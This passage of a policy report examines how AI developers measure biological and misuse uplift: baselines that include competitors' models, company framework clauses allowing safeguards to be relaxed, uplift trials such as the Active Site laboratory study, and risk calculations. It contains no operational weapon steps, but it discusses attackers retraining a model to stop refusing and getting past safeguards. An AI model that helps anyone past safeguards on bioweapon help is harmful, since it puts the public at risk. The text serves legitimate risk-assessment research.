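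Post-AI baselines can also miss the harm from models released at the same time. Suppose the yearly harm is 100 without two new models, 150 with either of them, and still 150 with both, because they help the same people with the same things. Each developer includes the other's model in the baseline and finds a marginal risk of zero, even though the two models together have added 50. Meta's framework of February 2025 is open to this problem, because a model meets its critical threshold only if the disaster would not occur without "this particular model". If two equally capable models were on the market, neither would meet the threshold.

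Courts have faced the same problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some jurisdictions would hold all five owners liable, and the same reasoning might one day apply to AI developers.

### The argument for looking at competitors

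There is a sensible argument for the competitor baseline, which is clearest in the case of theft. If an equally capable model is free to download, a company prevents very little misuse by spending heavily to protect its own weights. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 allows for lower security on roughly these grounds. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also seems to permit comparisons with open models when a company decides how well to protect its weights. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the code permits such comparisons for safety measures, such as training a model to refuse.

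OpenAI and Anthropic extended the argument to safeguards in general. In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI reasons that another developer's release of a model without safeguards could raise the baseline risk and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. OpenAI may then relax its requirements if it has rigorously confirmed that this has happened and judges that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer and share information to show that it does. Anthropic reasoned in its May 2025 policy that its own contribution to the risk would be small in such a case. It promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

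Safeguards also take time and money, and a company that adopts them may fall behind if its competitors don't. Williams and colleagues point out that this reason doesn't appear in any of the frameworks, though it would be a natural one.

To use the argument properly, a company has to establish three things, and Williams and colleagues think all three are hard to verify:

1. The competitor's model really is as capable as the threshold requires. Companies have trouble establishing this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025, it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that called for them. For a competitor's model, it may have only press releases and benchmarks that are hard to compare.

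2. The competitor's safeguards really are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and others don't show in a model's behaviour. Two developers can also use quite different techniques to the same effect.

3. Relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. For misuse, this requires attackers to know about the unguarded model, to be able to switch to it easily, and to gain nothing from using both.

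The last of these is probably the weakest part of the case. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, and 70 of them know about the competitor's unguarded model and can run it. If a better-known developer then drops its safeguards, the other 30 get help they did not have before. The 70 may benefit too, if the two models are good at different steps. The marginal risk is zero only if the competitor's model already helps everyone as much as both models together would. A company with a famous chatbot should be especially cautious about assuming this.

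Even a company that got all three right could help lower standards, because the least careful developer would set the baseline for everyone else. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits the damage, but its safeguards could still fall to just above the worst. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more people.

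The problem gets worse if companies include models that don't exist yet in the comparison. Anthropic's 2025 clause covered a competitor "on track to imminently pass" a threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warned in 2024 that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

### What the company frameworks allow

Williams and colleagues found references to competitors' models in six of thirteen frameworks: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The wording in force in October 2025 varied widely. Microsoft's framework counted what a model adds to available tools and information, "including currently available open-weights models". Amazon's compared a model with public research and "existing tools, such as internet search", which may or may not include other AI. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of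 certain protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it had dropped that line by September.

Guidance for the whole industry has the same ambiguity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says safety frameworks are especially valuable where a model is "not merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools", but it does not specify whether existing tools include recently released chatbots. The Forum has also warned that using marginal risk could lead to "risk creep".

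OpenAI's competitor clause dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI published its governance framework to meet new legal requirements in California and the EU. There, OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Since the GovAI review, Anthropic has removed its policy's clause about lowering safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 instead separates what the company plans to do whatever others do from what it recommends for the whole industry but cannot promise to do alone. Anthropic argues that this is a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It says this situation has not arisen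 yet.

Under the new policy, Anthropic may still go ahead with a model partly because other companies' models already pose similar risks, even when it judges the industry's total risk to be high. It must then publish what it knows about those competitors, how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it, as well as the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if their marginal risk is small.

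It is debatable whether this is stricter than the 2025 version. The explicit permission to lower safeguards is gone, and the disclosure rules are much more detailed. But Anthropic says that the earlier policy committed it to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels regardless of what others did, and that the new one makes the more ambitious measures a recommendation to the industry.

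### The Beam trial

Reflection AI says it applied a marginal-risk framework throughout its assessment of Beam. It rated the model "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, meaning that the model does not materially expand the threat landscape relative to comparable open-weight models. A new model can therefore receive this rating however dangerous the existing ones are.

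Part of the evidence on biological weapons was a small trial. Reflection recruited people with no scientific or technical education and no schooling beyond undergraduate level. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, without knowing which they had. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus in a laboratory, with no help except the model. An expert graded the plans against 14 weighted criteria, and nobody did any laboratory work.

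The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. Eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

The trial had no group without AI, so it could not directly measure how much either model helped. It also cannot rank the two models with any confidence, because only three people scored above zero. Two were in one group and one was in the other, which is the most even split possible with three people.

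One good argument does support Reflection's conclusion. Scores could not fall below zero, so Beam cannot have raised these people's average by more than the 0.4 points they got, whatever they would have scored with a search engine. If almost everybody fails with AI, an assessor can tell without a control group that the AI gave the average participant little help.

But the highest scores matter more than the average, because a single successful attacker could cause a pandemic. If novices with web search never get near 56 points, then one person in ten got a large boost from a model that anyone can download. If some of them do, the participant who scored 56 may have been unusually good at the task. A control group of far more than ten people could help to tell these cases apart. None of the ten Beam users came close to 56, but at 95% confidence, the share of such novices who can reach that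 score could still be as high as 26%.

The set-up may also have kept the scores down. A real attacker would have longer than five hours, and could use a search engine alongside the model. Beam's refusals may explain part of its low score. Beam refused 64.6% of the requests in a benchmark of high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse, while Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. An attacker who retrained Beam to stop refusing might do better than Reflection's participants.

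So the trial doesn't show whether either model gives material uplift. With many more participants, the same design could show whether Beam helps novices more than Kimi K3 does, which is the question Reflection set out to answer. Reflection says that the result is not statistically significant, that nobody checked whether the plans would work, and that the trial is only one piece of its evidence. Going from "no worse than Kimi" to "no material uplift" is an overreach, because the second claim needs a different baseline.

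### Finding people who work without AI

A control group without AI is harder to arrange than it was in 2021. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, and word processors and phones have built-in AI assistants. Researchers can block chatbots and turn off the AI answers in search, but the web itself has changed since 2021, and AI has written many of the new pages. An archived copy from 2021 would contain less AI-written text but also fewer pages. Participants working from home can also use a chatbot on another device.

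If some of the control group use AI, the model will look less helpful than it is. Suppose 30% of people succeed with a model and 10% without it, a difference of 20 points. If two in five members of the control group secretly use something just as good, the group's success rate rises to 18% and the measured uplift falls to 12 points. In general, when a share $c$ of the control group has equivalent help, the trial measures

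$$\text{measured uplift} = (1 - c) \times \text{true uplift}$$

Lack of practice at working without AI has the opposite effect. More than a billion people now use AI, and somebody who has relied on it for years may be slow at searching, reading technical papers and judging sources unaided. If people in 2021 would have succeeded 10% of the time without AI but today's participants manage only 6%, an AI-assisted rate of 30% gives a measured uplift of 24 percentage points when it should be 20. Researchers could recruit people who rarely use AI, but these people probably differ from others in age, education or attitude to technology. Giving the control group time to practise would help a little.

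The two errors may not cancel out, and a success rate alone doesn't show which is larger. Researchers should at least record what the control group actually used. They could also compare new models with the results of control groups from earlier years, if the task, recruitment and grading stay the same. That is a good reason to run a few large control groups now, before people who can work without AI become harder to find.

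Even a perfect pre-AI baseline has limited use in deciding whether to release one model, because attackers will still have all the other models if the developer withholds it. As AI improves, almost every new model will show a large uplift over web search, so the comparison will no longer distinguish the releases that add much risk from those that add little.

### Why both baselines belong in a report

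The two kinds of baseline fit together, because the uplift over a pre-AI baseline is the sum of what existing AI already gives an attacker and what the new model adds:

$$p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{pre}} = (p_{\text{existing}} - p_{\text{pre}}) + (p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{existing}})$$

In the table at the start of this section, the new model's uplift over web search was 14 points. The best open-weight model already provides 11 of those points, and the new model adds three. The developer can prevent the three-point increase by not releasing its model, but it can do very little about the other 11 points, which are for governments and whoever defends the targets to address. A report needs both the 14-point and three-point figures so that readers can see the serious problem that already exists without blaming this developer for it.

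Publishing both uplift figures also helps check the measurements. Somebody with web search and an open-weight model can ignore the model, so they should do at least as well as somebody with web search alone. The uplift over existing AI should therefore be no larger than the uplift over web search. If a trial finds otherwise, either the existing models mislead people or something has gone wrong with the trial.

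A developer may object that using the pre-AI figure holds it responsible for its competitors' models. Splitting the total into two parts mostly answers this. Cost is a stronger objection, since a third group of participants makes a trial about 50% larger. But for a company that has already paid experts to write and apply a grading scheme, adding a group with only web search is fairly cheap. A developer that can't afford one can still state which kind of baseline it used, as Alaga and Chen recommend. They also want developers to be more open about the factors behind the risk, and to prepare to reduce the total by the time it becomes unacceptably high. That requires someone to track the total, which a series of comparisons with the previous model won't do unless the first comparison was with a world without AI.

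## Turning a saving for the attacker into added risk

To convert an uplift figure such as "twelve months saved" or "four points more success" into an amount of harm, an assessor has to estimate how many people would attempt the attack with and without that uplift, and how often they would succeed.

### Two curves

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) convert the time an attacker saves into added risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

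The calculation starts with a success curve, $p(t)$, the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time $t$ on it. A helpful AI model moves this curve to the left, because the attacker reaches the same chance of success sooner. A separate willingness curve, $f(t)$, describes how much time would-be attackers are prepared to spend, which ranges from a few weeks to years.

To combine the curves, the assessor takes each amount of time, multiplies the share of attackers who would spend it by the chance of success it gives them, and adds up the results. Multiplying by the number of attempts a year and the harm per success then gives the expected yearly harm. In the notation of the four-number product from the start of this report, where $Na$ is the yearly number of attempts and $h$ the harm per success,

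$$R = N a h \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f(t)\, dt$$

The assessor calculates $R$ with and without the assistant, changing only the success curve, and subtracts to get the marginal risk.

The calculation counts safeguards as extra time. Testers measure how long it takes to get help from the assistant despite its safeguards, and the assessor adds that time to the attacker's total, which moves the success curve back to the right. If getting past the safeguards takes longer than the assistant's help saves, the attacker would do better without the assistant. This approach measures the model's abilities and its safeguards in the same unit, so a developer can compare the months the model saves with the months the safeguards add.

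### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people are motivated to carry out an attack that takes 24 months. Of these, 1% would work on it for 24 months, 2% for at least 18 and 3% for at least 12. Anyone who puts in the full time required has a 5% chance of success, and anyone who stops early has none. Ten people therefore work for the full 24 months, and the expected number of successes is 0.5.

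| Situation | Months needed | People who would spend them | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 24 | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Model halves the time | 12 | 30 | 5% | 1.5 |
| Model doubles the success rate | 24 | 10 | 10% | 1.0 |
| Model does both | 12 | 30 | 10% | 3.0 |
| Model does both, but safeguards add six months | 18 | 20 | 10% | 2.0 |

Halving the time adds 1.0 expected successes and doubling the success rate adds 0.5, but the two together add 2.5, because the higher success rate also applies to the 20 extra people. An assessor who measured the effects separately and added them would report 1.5 and miss 40% of the added risk.

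A trial that gave every participant as long as they needed would show the model doubling the success rate, from 5% to 10%, but the expected number of successes has risen sixfold. The rest of the increase comes from people who would not have finished the attack without the model. The trial can't show this part because the researchers decide who takes part and for how long.

The safeguards in the last row prevent 1.0 of the 2.5 added successes, so the marginal risk of the safeguarded model is 1.5. How much a six-month delay reduces risk depends entirely on the willingness curve. If everyone willing to spend 12 months were equally willing to spend 18, the same safeguards would prevent none of the added successes.

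Now suppose the attack needs a material that only ten people can get. If these are the same ten who would have spent 24 months anyway, halving the time changes nothing, because access is what limits the number of successes. If instead the ten are no more persistent than anybody else, the expected number of successes is only 0.005 at 24 months (ten people, of whom 1% persist and 5% of those succeed), and halving the time still triples it, to 0.015. An assessor who finds a bottleneck therefore needs to know who can get through it before dismissing a saving elsewhere.

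### What the two curves leave out

Clymer and colleagues list the assumptions behind their calculation and say that some are false, though an assessor can compensate by erring on the side of caution. One assumption is that the number of attempts each year is fixed, where an attempt means a novice spending more than two weeks on the attack. In their calculation, a better AI model therefore makes more attempts succeed but doesn't lead more people to try. The worked example has the same limitation, because it fixes the number of motivated people at 1,000. If news of the model raised that number to 1,500, the expected successes in the "does both" row would rise from 3.0 to 4.5.

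They also assume that attempts are independent, which rules out copycats and attackers who share what they have learned. Repeat attempts are also easy to miss. In the worked example, once the model has halved the time an attempt takes, the ten people willing to spend 24 months could each make two 12-month attempts, which would bring the total to 40 attempts and 4.0 expected successes.

The most important assumption for choosing which costs to count is that the AI affects risk only through time. An assessor would have to convert any money saved into months, and would assign zero marginal risk to a model that made each successful attack ten times as harmful but no quicker or more likely. The assumption may be acceptable for a lone novice, but it would not suit a criminal gang well.

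Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but argue that it is still generally more helpful than no model. That seems right as long as the developer publishes the curves along with the answer, so that critics can redraw them.

### Ratio or difference

With safeguards in place, the model in the worked example multiplies the expected number of successes by four. This ratio would be the same if there were ten motivated people instead of 1,000, or if each success did a hundred times as much harm, because those factors cancel out:

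$$\frac{R_1}{R_0} = \frac{\int p_1(t) f(t)\, dt}{\int p_0(t) f(t)\, dt}$$

The difference, by contrast, is 1.5 expected successes with 1,000 motivated people and 0.015 with ten. Much of the appeal of ratios is probably that an assessor can estimate one without knowing how many people want to carry out the attack or how much harm it would do, which are often the hardest things to learn. But whether anybody should worry depends on those numbers, and they cancel out of the ratio only if the model doesn't change them.

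Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a rare attack fivefold, from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000. It also raises the yearly number of successful frauds by a factor of 1.2, from 10,000 to 12,000. If each attack or fraud did $5,000 of damage, the rare attack would add $20 a year in expected harm and the frauds would add $10 million. The rare attack would have to do $2.5 billion of damage to add as much expected harm as the frauds.

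Some biological attacks could do that much damage. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% assuming language models had several further capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. This is another fivefold rise from a small rate. The increase is only 1.2 percentage points, but at 100,000 deaths per epidemic, it adds 1,200 expected deaths a year.

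A large increase in success at one step of an attack can also lead to a proportionally smaller increase in the final risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a future trial in which 25% of novices with language models complete a set of laboratory tasks, compared with 5% of those with only the internet. Under that assumption, the forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.7%, compared with 0.3% if only 5% succeeded with language models. So the forecasters expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to roughly double the risk.

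Part of the reason may be that their definition of an outbreak included laboratory accidents, and helping would-be attackers might hardly affect the risk of those. If accidents made up half of the original 0.3%, the risk of a deliberate outbreak would have risen nearly fourfold, from 0.15% to 0.55%. The forecasters may also have expected other obstacles to stop most of the newly skilled novices. The ratio grew between the trial and the final risk in the worked example but shrank here, so an assessor can't assume which way it will change.

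### Expert estimates and simulation

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI get expert estimates for each of the four numbers in the product and combine these estimates by simulation.

The experts see a benchmark task, such as a hacking exercise, and suppose it is the hardest one an AI can reliably solve. They then estimate each factor, such as how many people would attack or how often a given step would succeed, if attackers had that AI. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve relating each factor to benchmark scores. The experts first answer alone, then discuss and revise their answers, and the researchers combine the revised versions. Each answer includes a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident the expert is that the true value lies in that range.

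A computer then draws one value for every factor from these ranges and multiplies them. It repeats this many times (Monte Carlo simulation), and the spread of results shows how uncertain the total is. Each round uses values from only one expert, so that an expert's pessimism about attackers stays paired with their pessimism about defences. The final estimate can be the probability that yearly damage will exceed some amount, which is easier to compare with a limit than a single figure for damage.

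Murray and colleagues estimate the probability of each step rather than its cost, because cost mixes time, money and knowledge, which someone would have to convert into a common unit. They acknowledge that estimates based on cost alone might give a simpler notion of uplift. Their approach still requires judgments about cost, because an expert who estimates how many more attacks an AI would cause has to decide whether the attackers are short of time, money or skill, and experts who decide differently will give different estimates.

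The simulation also treats the number of attackers and their chance of success as unrelated, although Murray and colleagues would expect more people to try when success is more likely. In the worked example, suppose an assessor thinks there will be either ten or 30 attackers, with a success rate of either 5% or 10%, and considers each value equally likely. If the two are unrelated, the average is 1.5 expected successes, and the worst case, 3.0, has a 25% chance. If the larger number of attackers always comes with the higher success rate, the average rises to 1.75 and the worst case has a 50% chance.

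The estimates are also less reliable for catastrophes, because the experts' ranges describe their uncertainty about the average and not how widely individual attacks vary around it. Murray and colleagues say this probably understates the risk where a few extreme events cause most of the harm, and they recommend modelling such events separately.

It is also unclear how well experts can make these estimates. The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey, who included biosecurity experts and virologists, had earlier predicted the results of a laboratory trial with novices. Their median forecasts were that 12% would succeed with only the internet and 27% with language models as well. The actual figures were about 7% and 5%. Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%, while people with a record of accurate forecasting came closest. This result supports Murray and colleagues'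 practice of having skilled forecasters question the experts' reasoning during the discussion, though a single noisy trial doesn't prove that specialists always overestimate uplift.

### When attackers and defenders react

Critics of the SaferAI method object that the number of attacks can jump once an attack becomes profitable. The fake bank fraud earns $3,000 per victim, so cutting the gang's cost per victim from $5,000 to $3,100 would not lead to more attacks. A further cut to $2,900 could draw in every gang that knows about the fraud, but an assessor who extrapolated from the first cut would predict no effect.

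Suppose each success in the worked example does $10 million of damage. Expected damage is then $5 million without the model and $30 million with a model that halves the time and doubles the success rate. The targets respond to their losses by spending $5 million on protection, which cuts the success rate from 10% to 6% and the damage to $18 million. The full cost of the model's arrival is $18 million, made up of $13 million in added damage and the $5 million that the targets would not otherwise have spent. An assessor who leaves out the targets' response will report a marginal risk of $25 million, which is too high. One who includes it but counts only the damage from attacks will report $13 million, which is too low.

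If the targets would have bought the protection anyway, it belongs in the baseline as well. In Clymer and colleagues' method, such defences lower either the chance of success or the harm per success. A measure that halves the harm of every successful attack, whether or not the attacker used AI, halves the marginal risk but leaves the ratio unchanged.

The SaferAI researchers accept both objections. In their estimates, they hold defences constant while AI improves and treat the factors as independent. They could link the factors statistically, but the experts would then have to estimate the strength of every link, and bad estimates might do more harm than good.

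The critics would rather ask experts directly how much damage a given AI will cause, because they think a good expert will already have allowed for profits, defences and anything else that matters. The researchers answer that experts find narrow questions easier, and that two people who give different totals may be imagining different attacks. Breaking the total down also shows which factor affects it most. The critics reply that agreement on narrow questions means little if the experts would disagree with how the researchers combine the answers.

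Both sides have a point, so it makes sense to ask experts for direct estimates of the damage as well as the narrow estimates that are multiplied together to calculate it. If the direct estimates are ten times the calculated figure, the calculation is probably missing something, such as a jump in the number of attacks, or the experts haven't thought through their totals. The researchers say they would like to make this comparison but have lacked the time and money.

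### How many more people would try

The number of people who would attempt an attack at a lower cost is the least known input. Researchers can test in trials whether a model helps, but no trial can show how many people would become terrorists if attacks were easier.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic at 0.15% today and 1.0% with a hypothetical AI that gives strong help with both laboratory work and planning. The second figure has a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies a similar calculation to biological risk but gives no number because the evidence is too thin. Righetti's wide range conveys much the same uncertainty, but it also lets readers see which inputs the uncertainty comes from.

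One of the main inputs is what Righetti calls the radicalisation rate, the share of capable people who would put at least a month of effort into an attack in a given year. His central estimate for people with a science or engineering degree is 0.03 per million, within a range of 0.003 to 0.3. The experts and forecasters he surveyed gave answers from 0.01 to 100 per million. Historical records are of limited help because they leave out plots that the police stopped quietly or that the plotters abandoned. Public sources show about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years, while some specialists believe that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

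The rate of attempts probably also rises as attacks get easier. Righetti points out that somebody who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to start than somebody who expects three months and a 20% chance. In his AI scenario, the rate doubles for science graduates and the general public but stays the same for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology. Multiplying out his central values suggests that this doubling accounts for nearly half of the added risk. The doubling is a reasonable guess, but no uplift trial could confirm it.

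The same problem appears in the worked example when only the share of people who would spend 12 months on the attack changes. If that share is 3%, a model that halves the time and doubles the success rate adds 2.5 expected successes. At 1.1% it adds 0.6, and at 20% it adds 19.5. Uplift trials would give identical results in all three cases. An assessor should therefore publish the added risk for several plausible willingness curves and say which one the conclusion relies on. Righetti thinks government agencies, which have access to private information about failed and abandoned plots, may be better able than outside researchers to narrow the range.

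## Assessing biological misuse: skill, time and success in the laboratory

Most assessments of biological misuse examine how much a model helps novices (people with little or no laboratory experience) compared with web search. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, trace the focus on novices to an early division between two kinds of AI. Biosecurity researchers expected language models to "raise the floor" by making expert knowledge accessible to novices. They expected specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, to "raise the ceiling" by helping experts design more dangerous pathogens. The division is becoming less clear because AI agents that write code could help people modify or build the specialised tools.

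Companies' thresholds also cover novices. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic first asks whether a model could significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Science graduates far outnumber virologists, so such a model could greatly increase the number of possible attackers.

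Assessments compare AI with web search because that is what a novice would otherwise use. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) calls the internet the most easily accessible alternative to AI, but adds that it is full of contradictory and misleading information and that a website can't help somebody who gets stuck halfway through.

The first trials with this baseline found little benefit from AI. Chan and colleagues cite an OpenAI study of 100 people, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage, and an exercise by the research organisation RAND, in which AI made no significant difference to the viability of attack plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) points out that RAND had only 15 teams and used models from the summer of 2023. Both studies scored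 what people wrote, so neither could show whether anyone could have done the laboratory work.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of its kind, run by the non-profit Active Site. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks at a laboratory in Massachusetts. About four in five were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

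Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. The researchers considered three of the tasks the core of the process. They gave participants an equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and let them try as often as they liked.

The design dealt with several problems that weaken smaller trials. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to groups. The AI group's models ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests, so refusals were less likely to hide what the models could do. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The researchers blocked AI on the control group's devices, including the AI answers in search results, and only four of its 76 members later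 reported using AI, in at most a quarter of sessions. Even if those four had used it all the time, the trial would have measured about 95% of the true uplift.

The table gives the share of each group that succeeded.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
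| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |

The first row shows the main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance. Four people completed the core tasks with AI and five without it. The risk ratio is 0.79, but its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

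The risk difference is more informative here. At 95% confidence, AI lowered the completion rate by no more than about ten percentage points and raised it by no more than about seven. The trial therefore makes the 15-point rise that forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey expected very unlikely, but it can't rule out a doubling from 6.6%. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, and they calculate that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Reliably detecting a doubling from such a low rate would take roughly 300 people in each group.

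AI users did better at four of the five individual tasks. None of these differences was statistically significant across all participants, although the one for growing cells came close. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of AI users succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of the others, a significant difference. That result deserves some caution, because testing several tasks in both the full group and this subgroup gives several chances to find a difference by luck.

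Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimate that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. This is weaker evidence than a measure registered in advance, because the researchers turned to the model after the trial, when the completion rates had proved too low to show much.

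The AI group also finished one task, growing cells, about six days sooner on average and with fewer attempts. The calculation counts anyone who never succeeded as having taken until the end of the study, so the six-day difference reflects both more successes in the AI group and faster work. The researchers found no significant difference in time for the other tasks or for the whole core sequence.

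Finally, the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, a larger share of people with AI than without it completed the step. These results are not independent evidence, because someone who starts a task well is counted again at each later step. A fuller analysis put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

### "No uplift" and "some uplift"

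From these results, an assessor who counts the novices who could do all the core work would report no uplift, while one who measures how far the novices got, or how soon they could grow cells, would report some. Active Site gives both answers in its summary and explains that when only about 6% of 76 people succeed, one or two lucky participants can change the result. A small effect is easier to see when success rates are closer to 50%.

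The measures can even point in opposite directions. Multiplying the success rates for the three core tasks gives 2.0% with AI and 1.2% without, which would mean AI raised the chance of finishing by more than half. The actual rates were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without. These are higher than the products because the same people tended to succeed at several tasks, in part because participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce a virus. Multiplying average rates is a common way to estimate the success of a long attack, but here it would have got the direction of the main result wrong and overlooked the few capable people who finished.

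The right measure of risk depends on how long the attacker keeps going. For someone who gives up after eight weeks, it is the completion rate, which shows no gain. Someone prepared to spend a year would continue from wherever they were in week eight, and a head start could help them finish, but only if they can get past the next obstacle. In assembling DNA, AI users were ahead at every step except the last, where they fell slightly behind.

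The most reasonable reading is that the models of mid-2025 helped novices a little, but probably not enough to make much difference to how many finished in eight weeks. Neither completion rate is an estimate of how often a real attack would succeed, because the participants had a working laboratory, did the tasks separately, and in some cases did simplified versions of them.

### Wrong plans and unskilled hands

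The DNA task at first seemed to show that AI couldn't make up for a lack of laboratory practice. Before starting the physical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection, which they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis recorded 56 of them as requesting the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 went on to succeed, so the other 44 seemed to have known what to do but failed to do it in the laboratory.

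*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio that checked this against the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the AI. Many people had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and four more chose the right pieces but the wrong way of joining them. That left at most 29 people with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of them (41%) succeeded, whereas the original count implied a success rate of 21%.

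Of the 60 people, 31 failed with an unworkable plan and 17 failed with a workable one. Some of the 31 would have failed at the bench anyway, but the plan was the first problem for more people than the physical work was. If all 60 had had a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That figure is optimistic, because the people who found a workable plan were probably more capable in other ways too.

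The original count also measured the wrong cost. It recorded whether people requested the right materials, which is closer to a question of access, but many people failed because they lacked the skill to know which of those materials to use.

Bad advice from the AI explains part of the problem. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials for this task, and Rodriguez and colleagues found frequent errors in the conversations. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered, and they handle badly worded questions better, so repeating the trial with them would probably show more uplift. Nobody can tell from the old conversations how much more, because novices would still have to follow the advice and notice when something had gone wrong.

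These counts cover only the AI group, but 14 of the 76 people with only the internet also completed the DNA task. Without the same counts for them, we can't tell whether the AI led to more or fewer unworkable plans than web search did.

### The argument over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. For example, an experienced biologist may see that a culture is unhealthy without being able to explain how they can tell. Sceptics of AI-enabled biological attacks often argue that novices fail for lack of tacit knowledge, so improving their written plans makes no difference. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, some people took the Active Site result as confirmation of this view, while others thought the models weren't good enough yet.

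Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term "tacit knowledge" groups together skills of very different difficulty. With colleagues at SecureBio, they estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without. By their estimate, learning to carry out a whole procedure reliably or to recognise common failures takes weeks to months, learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier, but think that basic laboratory skill is a weak one. As evidence, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees that US institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who take part each year in a competition to engineer biological systems.

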